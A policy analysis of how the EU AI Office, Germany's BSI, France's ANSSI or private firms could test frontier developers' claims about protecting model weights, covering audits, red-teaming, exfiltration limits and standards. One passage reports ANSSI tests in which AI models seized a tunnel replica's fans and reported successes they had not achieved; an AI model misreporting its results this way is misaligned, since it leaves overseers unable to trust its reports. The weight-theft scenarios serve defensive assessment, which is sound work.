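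On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute. It started as a "virtual" institution that draws on existing security capacities at BSI and safety capacities at the Federal Network Agency (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The institute is to evaluate advanced models and advise the government. It has no regulatory powers, so it could not order a developer to protect a model better, even if it had told ministers that the model would be dangerous in the hands of criminals.

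BSI has also studied the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to Hesse's summary of the German government's answers to parliament (*Bundesregierung*, 2026). By late October, BSI was still in talks with Anthropic about Mythos and had not run its own tests on the model, although ENISA had been testing Mythos 5 since September.

In October, Unternehmen-Heute's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* reported that BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, had accused all the large AI companies, in both the US and China, of paying far too little attention to security. She wanted rules that go beyond voluntary commitments, and a body to check that companies follow them. Her complaint was mainly about AI agents that attack other people's systems, so it is not evidence that BSI has found weaknesses in how any developer stores its weights. But a body with the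 technical skills to check for that risk could probably also help to check how weights are stored.

ANSSI belongs to INESIA, the French government's network for evaluating AI, which has studied how AI affects the security of critical computer systems, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*. In December 2026, ANSSI published a report with the research institute Inria and PEReN, a government centre of digital expertise. *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) describes tests involving flaws in the Linux operating system and a replica of a road tunnel. The AI models took control of the replica's fans, but also reported successes they had not achieved. The tests show that ANSSI and its partners can build a realistic target and judge an attack on it, which is close to what testing a developer's defences would require. Like ENISA's tests,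 they do not check whether a model's weights are secure.

AI has recently helped make progress on mathematical problems that underlie some encryption methods. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA et cryptographie* (2026), ANSSI sees no immediate operational threat from this, but wants organisations to move sensitive systems to quantum-resistant encryption by the end of 2030. For model weights, the risk from weak encryption is greatest when a developer sends them between data centres. A spy could record the encrypted transfer now and decrypt it years later if the key exchange method turned out to be weak, although the model might be outdated by then.

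### What expertise could the agencies lend?

BSI, which belongs to the German interior ministry, and ANSSI, which works under the French prime minister, have specialists who look for weaknesses in government networks, help organisations after break-ins and track hacking groups. Neither agency is an intelligence service, so they could not simply lend the AI Office a team of state hackers. Other services, such as Germany's BND and France's DGSE, spy on foreign targets.

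In April 2025, for example, ANSSI published a report on the methods of APT28, a hacking group that France linked to Russian military intelligence. This kind of knowledge could help the AI Office judge a Security Goal, because signatories of the Code must plan for every "expected" attacker. If ANSSI knew that a state-backed group had tried to break into several AI companies, the AI Office would have a much stronger reason to reject a goal that left out such attackers.

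ANSSI also has experience with cloud security through its SecNumCloud scheme, which its head, Vincent Strubel, discussed in Clubic's *Chiffrement vs Police* (2026). Cloud services can earn the scheme's security qualification after an independent assessment. The qualification covers the cloud service, so it would not show whether a developer renting the servers gave too many of its own employees access to the weights.

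### National security and the sharing of intelligence

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU's Court of Justice has held that a government can't set aside EU law just by invoking national security, so private AI developers remain subject to the Commission's powers. But Article 88 of the AI Act preserves the division of powers in the EU treaties, and the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a developer stored an adapted model on a French military network, France would have strong grounds to refuse the AI Office access to that network.

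Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU also allows a member state to withhold intelligence if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A government may still share intelligence voluntarily, but it sometimes needs permission from the source. If a US agency told Germany about a planned theft, Germany would normally need that agency's permission to tell the Commission. The AI Office would also need staff with security clearance and a secure place to store the intelligence it received.

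Even if a government shared its intelligence, the AI Office could hardly base a fine on it, because a company facing a fine has the right to respond to the evidence. Intelligence is more useful for deciding what to ask. For example, if a German intelligence service learned that foreign spies were applying for jobs at AI companies under false names, it could suggest that the AI Office ask every developer how it vets new engineers. The developers would not need to know why, and the office could use their answers as evidence.

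NIS2 may also prevent authorities from sharing ordinary inspection results with the AI Office. An authority may pass confidential business information to the Commission only where necessary for applying NIS2. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the directive, any exchange must also protect the security and commercial interests of the companies concerned. If BSI found that a cloud company's administrators could read a developer's weights, it could order the company to fix the flaw, but it might not be allowed to send its report to the AI Office for use under the AI Act. The office might then never learn that the weights had been exposed.

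### Should these agencies have a formal role?

One argument for giving national agencies a formal role is that they already employ people who can judge a data centre's security, and they know the local sites. It is unclear how many people at the AI Office have those skills. Lawmakers could extend the existing Omnibus rules on AI systems to models, so that a national team could inspect a site at the AI Office's request, and add a clause allowing the team to share the results. The Commission would still decide whether the protection was adequate, which would avoid 27 different national interpretations.

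National authorities could also lend staff to the AI Office, a smaller step that would not need a new law. The Commission already borrows staff from national governments, so a data centre specialist from BSI could spend two years at the AI Office. The specialist could help the office write better questions and evaluate the answers, but would have no right to enter a building.

One objection is that governments and companies may not trust the inspectors. A list of weaknesses in a developer's defences would be valuable to any intelligence service, including those of EU member states. A US company might also suspect that French officials would favour Mistral, and Mistral might worry about officials from other countries. The AI Office could limit these risks by choosing inspectors from several states and having them report only to the Commission, but a government could still pressure the inspectors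 it employs.

Enforcement also conflicts with voluntary cooperation. Pralle and colleagues report that German interest groups want the new institute kept clearly separate from BSI and the Federal Network Agency, because developers may share more with scientists than with regulators. If BSI could report a developer to the AI Office, the developer might stop speaking openly to BSI. This is a good reason to keep the institute out of inspections, but a weaker reason to keep BSI out, because months of voluntary talks with Anthropic had not led to any BSI tests of Mythos.

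Commercial secrecy is easier to deal with. Inspectors would see network plans, supplier contracts and perhaps unreleased products, and each additional agency would be another place these could leak from. Using a small team that took no copies away would reduce this risk.

The US government could be the biggest obstacle to such an inspection. According to ntv's *US-Regierung gibt Blockade von Anthropics KI-Modellen auf* (2026), it saw Anthropic's Mythos as a potential cyberweapon and kept its June order against foreign access in place until around the end of the month. That dispute was only about using the model. The US government would probably object more strongly if a foreign security agency wanted to see how a US company protects its model weights.

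The June order also strengthened calls in Germany for more independence. The Social Democrat politician Johannes Schätzl wanted BSI to be able to analyse advanced models on its own, according to osna.fm's *German Security Experts Warn of Strategic Risk*. More staff and a formal role would help BSI at European sites, but it would still need the US government's consent and the developer's cooperation to inspect the servers in California or Texas.

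## How could a developer's security claims be tested, and by whom?

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that ten professional hackers with €1 million could not steal its best model. An assessor could read the company's documents, ask for certificates, examine its server settings and logs, or hire people to attempt the theft. Only an attempted theft tests the claim directly. The Code of Practice largely lets the developer decide whether outsiders attempt one.

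### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own description | What the company says it does | Whether employees and machines do it |
| An ISO 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report | An outside auditor found that the company follows its security procedures | Whether those procedures would stop a particular attacker |
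| A review of settings and logs | How the defences are set up, and what the systems have recorded | Unknown software flaws, forgotten machines and deleted logs |
| An outside penetration test | Whether a small team can break into agreed systems in a short time | Routes outside the agreed systems, and more patient attackers |
| A full simulated attack by a team of stated strength | Whether a comparable attacker can reach the weights, and whether anybody notices | Stronger attackers, untried routes and later changes |

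A developer can easily write a good description of its security without having good security. For example, METR wrote its sample safety and security framework for a hypothetical developer, so the document has no real security behind it. An assessor still needs the description because it contains the claims to be tested.

A developer can have outsiders examine its security through ISO 27001 certification or a SOC 2 report. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company assesses its own risks, chooses measures to deal with them and shows an auditor that it follows its procedures. For a SOC 2 report, which is common in the US, an accounting firm examines security measures that the company has described. A Type 1 report covers the design of those measures on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several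 months.

Neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 specifies what kind of attacker a company must be able to stop. The company also chooses which parts of its business the audit covers. If it chooses only the service it sells to customers, the auditor may never look at the research computers that hold the next model. Auditors also tend to check samples. They might confirm that a manager approved each of 40 requests for access, without asking whether a thief could bypass the approval system.

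Reviewers can inspect the actual machines by checking their settings and logs. This is the best way to test a claim about all copies or all accounts, because software can check thousands of them. But settings show only how a system should behave, and a flaw in the software can make it behave differently.

In a penetration test, a security firm tries to break into agreed systems and reports the flaws it finds. Two testers working for two weeks put in 20 working days. The outside attackers in the Code's minimum Security Goal are ten professionals working for several months. Over half a year, they could put in about 1,250 days, more than 60 times as many. If the two testers find no flaws, that is only weak evidence that the ten attackers would fail.

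A full simulated attack, often called red-teaming, is a more realistic test. The attacking team gets months, a budget and a target, such as a dummy file that the company stores the same way as its model weights. The team may try to trick employees or enter buildings. Only a few people at the company know about the test, so it also shows whether the security staff would notice a theft. The European Commission considers such a theft a serious incident that providers must report.

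If the team succeeds, it has proved that the defences can fail, but a failed attempt proves much less, because a team with a 50% chance of success would still fail half the time. To be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 20%, an assessor would need 14 independent attempts that all failed, which would cost €14 million at €1 million each.

Testers can learn more from one attempt if they skip the first steps of the attack. For example, the developer might give them an ordinary employee's laptop and see how far they get. It also makes sense to review settings, because testers need only one route to succeed and may never try the others.

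The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies selected by their supervisors to run simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. The largest banks must use external testers. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for AI developers.

### When does the Code call for an outside reviewer?

Appendix 4.5 of the Code covers "security assurance", meaning checks that a signatory's defences meet its Security Goal. According to Zacherl's copy, the appendix has seven objectives, the first of which is "independent external validation of security mitigation effectiveness if internal expertise is inadequate". To achieve it, signatories promise regular external security reviews "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks".

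Signatories also promise frequent red-teaming and competitive bug bounty programmes, both "as appropriate". Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who find and report flaws, but the Code's version covers only "public-facing endpoints", such as a login page or the programming interface that customers use. An outsider might find a way to take over a customer's account, but would not learn, for example, that 500 employees can copy the model's weights.

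The other four objectives do not contain the words "as appropriate". Signatories promise to test the integrity of their staff periodically, for instance by having somebody pose as a competitor and offer money for information. They also promise to set up a secure channel through which outsiders can report security problems, to install tools that detect suspicious activity on all networks and devices, and to have a security team respond to the alerts.

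Appendix 4.5 does not require the red team to come from outside the developer. A developer that considers its own experts good enough could therefore follow the whole appendix without letting outsiders test anything beyond its public website.

The condition about internal expertise has a weakness, because the developer is the first to judge whether it is met. A company that lacks expertise may not realise what it is missing. It also has a reason to judge itself generously, since an outside review costs money and may reveal problems that delay a launch.

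Testers need independence as well as expertise. The engineers who designed an access control system may know it better than any consultant, but they may repeat any mistaken assumptions behind its design when they test it. An employee who finds a serious flaw a week before a launch may hesitate to tell the managers who want to go ahead.

The Code is stricter about tests of what a model can do. Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to take part, even if the signatory has its own experts, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators. The signatory must start searching for them early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

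Secrecy alone does not justify the weaker rule for security reviews. A report on a developer's security weaknesses would help a thief, but model evaluators also create security risks, because they may receive access to a version with few safeguards. The Code addresses those risks by requiring suitable security protocols and keeping the rule on background checks for people with access to the weights, and it could have applied the same precautions to security reviewers. Another reason to treat security differently is that a leading developer may employ better security specialists than the firms it could hire.

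The AI Office doesn't have to accept a signatory's judgement of its own expertise. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key decisions about how they mitigate systemic risks, and provide this information on request. A decision to skip outside review seems to count. The AI Office could ask who made it, what experience the internal team has, and when the team last tested itself against the attackers described in the Security Goal.

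A developer should already have someone responsible for checking its security claims. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, including "risk assurance", according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). If the person responsible for assurance reports to the head of security, the company is still checking its own work.

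The Code could also make signatories explain the decision without being asked. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Code leaves companies too much freedom over how they justify their choices, and proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which a company has to make a judgement and disclose it. The article's examples concern model testing, but "Is our own security expertise adequate?" would fit on the same list. The AI Office could then see which companies answered yes and compare their reasons.

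If a signatory hires a reviewer, the Code's glossary requires the reviewer to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory. The glossary sets no threshold, but a firm that earned half its income from one developer would probably fail this test, while one that earned 2% would probably pass.

### What have developers disclosed?

Some developers have said that outsiders check their security, but they have published few details. In March 2025, OpenAI announced a partnership with the security firm SpecterOps to test its defences with simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. It also raised the maximum reward in its bug bounty programme from $20,000 to $100,000. The following month, OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, listed regular validation by third-party auditors as a security measure.

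SpecterOps's work could be the strongest kind of evidence in the table. But OpenAI's announcement did not specify the team's size, how long it would have or whether it would try to reach model weights, so outsiders cannot tell which of the Code's attackers the team resembled.

Anthropic has an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 reports. In May 2025, it introduced stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Its policy at the time called for independent testing by expert red teams, but its announcement of the new measures did not include results from such a test.

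In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" third-party evaluators, who would work inside it. Martino Lena notes that this came only days after Anthropic withheld a new model, Mythos 5.1, from the UK's AI Security Institute before release. Embedded evaluators who study a model's behaviour might notice colleagues sharing passwords, but they would need a separate assignment to test how well the company protects its model weights.

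Outsiders can compare companies more easily on model testing than on security. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) covers safety tests of models from eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but does not cover the protection of weights.

Companies have good reason not to publish a full security report, and may have commissioned reviews they never announced. But they could publish a summary of how many testers took part, how long they worked, what access they started with and whether they reached the target. The public would learn much more from this summary than from a certificate, and it would not help a thief find weaknesses.

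### A worked example: how fast could the weights leave?

Suppose a developer writes in its Model Report that no interface to its best model can send out more than 10 GB of data a day. The model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, so its weights take up 1,000 GB. At that rate, a thief would need 100 days to copy them, which should give the company time to notice.

But the model may have 20 such interfaces, each with its own limit. A thief who controlled all of them could take 200 GB a day and finish in five days. The sentence in the Model Report would still be true, but a reviewer who had only the report could easily miscalculate how long the theft would take.

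Other details can matter just as much:

| Situation | Most data that can leave in a day | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One interface | 10 GB | 100 days |
| Twenty interfaces that share one limit | 10 GB | 100 days |
| Twenty interfaces with separate limits | 200 GB | 5 days |
| The same, but the thief finds a compressed copy that uses half a byte per parameter | 200 GB | 2.5 days |
| A backup connection with no daily limit, at 1 GB a second | 86,400 GB | About 17 minutes |

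A shared limit on total output that was low enough to stop a thief from taking the weights would also shut down a popular service. Such a service may send a billion answers a day. At 4 kilobytes each, these add up to 4,000 GB, four times the size of the weights. The developer would need other defences, such as a separate machine that lets only ordinary answers through, and the assessor would have to test that machine too.

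To check the developer's claim, the assessor should ask for:

- a list of every connection from the machines that hold the weights, including connections for backups, remote maintenance and transfers between data centres
- the actual setting of each limit, and whether the limits apply separately or together
- the size and location of the smallest usable copy of the model
- a list of people who can raise a limit, and whether a second person has to approve the change
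- traffic records for at least the past 100 days, the time a slow thief would need
- the amount of data that triggers an alert, and how long staff took to respond to recent alerts.

The assessor should compare the list of connections with the network equipment, because a company's own diagram may leave out a forgotten test server. The assessor should also check where the limit operates. If it is a program on the same server as the weights, an intruder who takes over that server may be able to switch it off.

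In the last step, the assessor could simulate a theft by placing a terabyte of random data on one of the servers and trying to send it out through every connection. The test puts no real weights at risk because the data is random. If all 20 interfaces sent data at their limits and the security team took two days to react, 400 GB, or 40% of the data, would already have left.

Even this test covers only theft over the network. A daily limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the data centre.

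### Does any European standard cover the protection of weights?

A harmonised standard could settle some of these questions in advance, for instance by requiring companies to count all interfaces together. As of December 2026, no harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist or be in development.

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the Commission can ask the European standards organisations for standards on the duties in Chapter V, which include the cybersecurity duty. But the Commission says the standards now in development focus on high-risk AI systems. An explanation of the Commission's position published by the Council of the EU describes two requests, from 2023 and 2025, both about requirements for high-risk systems. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes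 a guide to the planned standards as aimed at providers of high-risk systems.

Cybersecurity is one of the ten areas in the Commission's request for standards. The cybersecurity standard will support Article 15, which is not mainly about theft. A developer might find useful methods in the standard, but following it would not create a presumption of compliance with Article 55.

Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act with a focus on general-purpose AI models* reports that the Commission has also indicated it will work with standards organisations on documentation, evaluation and risk management. Risk management could include security, but a general standard might only require a company to have a process for choosing its defences, without specifying how to test them.

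A standard for protecting model weights would probably take years. In October 2025, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the standards for high-risk AI systems, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the end of 2026 as the target, more than three years after the Commission's first request. At the same pace, a standard requested in early 2027 would be ready in 2030. The Commission would then have to review it before it had legal effect.

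A weak standard could make enforcement harder. The Commission explains that a presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If a standard required only a limit for each interface, the developer in the example could follow it and still lose its weights in five days. The AI Office would then have to prove that the protection was inadequate.

Existing international standards do not automatically provide a common test of developers' security claims. The Commission considers ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, insufficiently aligned with the Act's rules on quality management, and has asked for a new standard. An ISO 27001 certificate gives no presumption of compliance with Article 55. Revising the Code may be the quickest way to set a common test, since the Commission can do that without waiting for a standard.

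### Who should do the testing?

Private security firms are the most readily available testers. In 2024, RAND recommended that AI companies use third parties for advanced red-teaming that realistically simulates the relevant attackers. Private firms already test the security of banks and governments, and a developer can give them access to its systems by contract, wherever its servers are.

A developer that chooses and pays the testing firm can leave its weakest systems out of the test, and a firm that hopes for another contract may soften its conclusions. These problems would be smaller if the AI Office approved the scope of the test and received the full report directly from the firm. The Office could also choose the firm itself, using the Commission's power to appoint experts for an evaluation.

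The AI Office could instead build its own team, which would not depend on developers for income and could compare several companies by the same method. According to Uuk, the organisations behind the open letter on verifying companies' claims also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

Such a team would be hard to staff. If the AI Office assigned ten people to simulate the Code's outside attacker for half a year, it would use about a quarter of its AI safety unit to test one company. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that proper testing of AI models requires highly qualified specialists, experience and enough time. Testing a developer's defences also requires all three.

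Hungary has proposed a more ambitious version, a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts who would work alongside developers as they build and test models (Bede 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). The experts could assess risks and slow or stop a model they considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister responsible for technology, argued on 1 December that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough. The title of the European Commission's *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models with systemic risk* suggests that the AI Office is interested in a related idea.

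Experts present during training could check how well the weights are protected months before a Model Report was due. But Hungary's proposal is about AI safety in general, so the team might not include anyone who can test a data centre's security. Permanent access would also create new insiders, whose accounts a thief could try to take over. And a power to stop a model during its development would probably need new legislation, because it is unclear whether the Act applies before release.

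Joint teams could combine the AI Office's powers with the skills of national agencies such as BSI and ANSSI. An agency's specialists could plan the simulated attack, and the AI Office could decide whether the results showed a breach of Article 55. However, the agencies face legal limits, and companies might distrust them. The agencies would also have to take specialists away from protecting their own countries' networks.

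None of these bodies could easily test a claim that a developer can keep out a state. RAND's two highest classes cover attacks by states, in which the attacker has 100 or 1,000 people. Intelligence services are best able to imitate such attacks, but a US developer is unlikely to invite a European one to test its servers. Private firms employ some former government hackers but cannot lawfully do everything a spy would, such as secretly altering a supplier's chips or threatening an employee's family.

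A smaller team can still test part of the claim if the developer gives it an advantage that normally only a state could obtain. For example, the team might start with an administrator's account, to simulate a spy who has worked at the company for years, or with control of one server, to simulate chips that left the factory with a hidden flaw. If the team reached the weights within a week, the developer would have little basis for claiming to be safe from states. If the team failed, the assessor would know that the remaining defences had held against those advantages, but a state might have others that are unknown outside its intelligence services.
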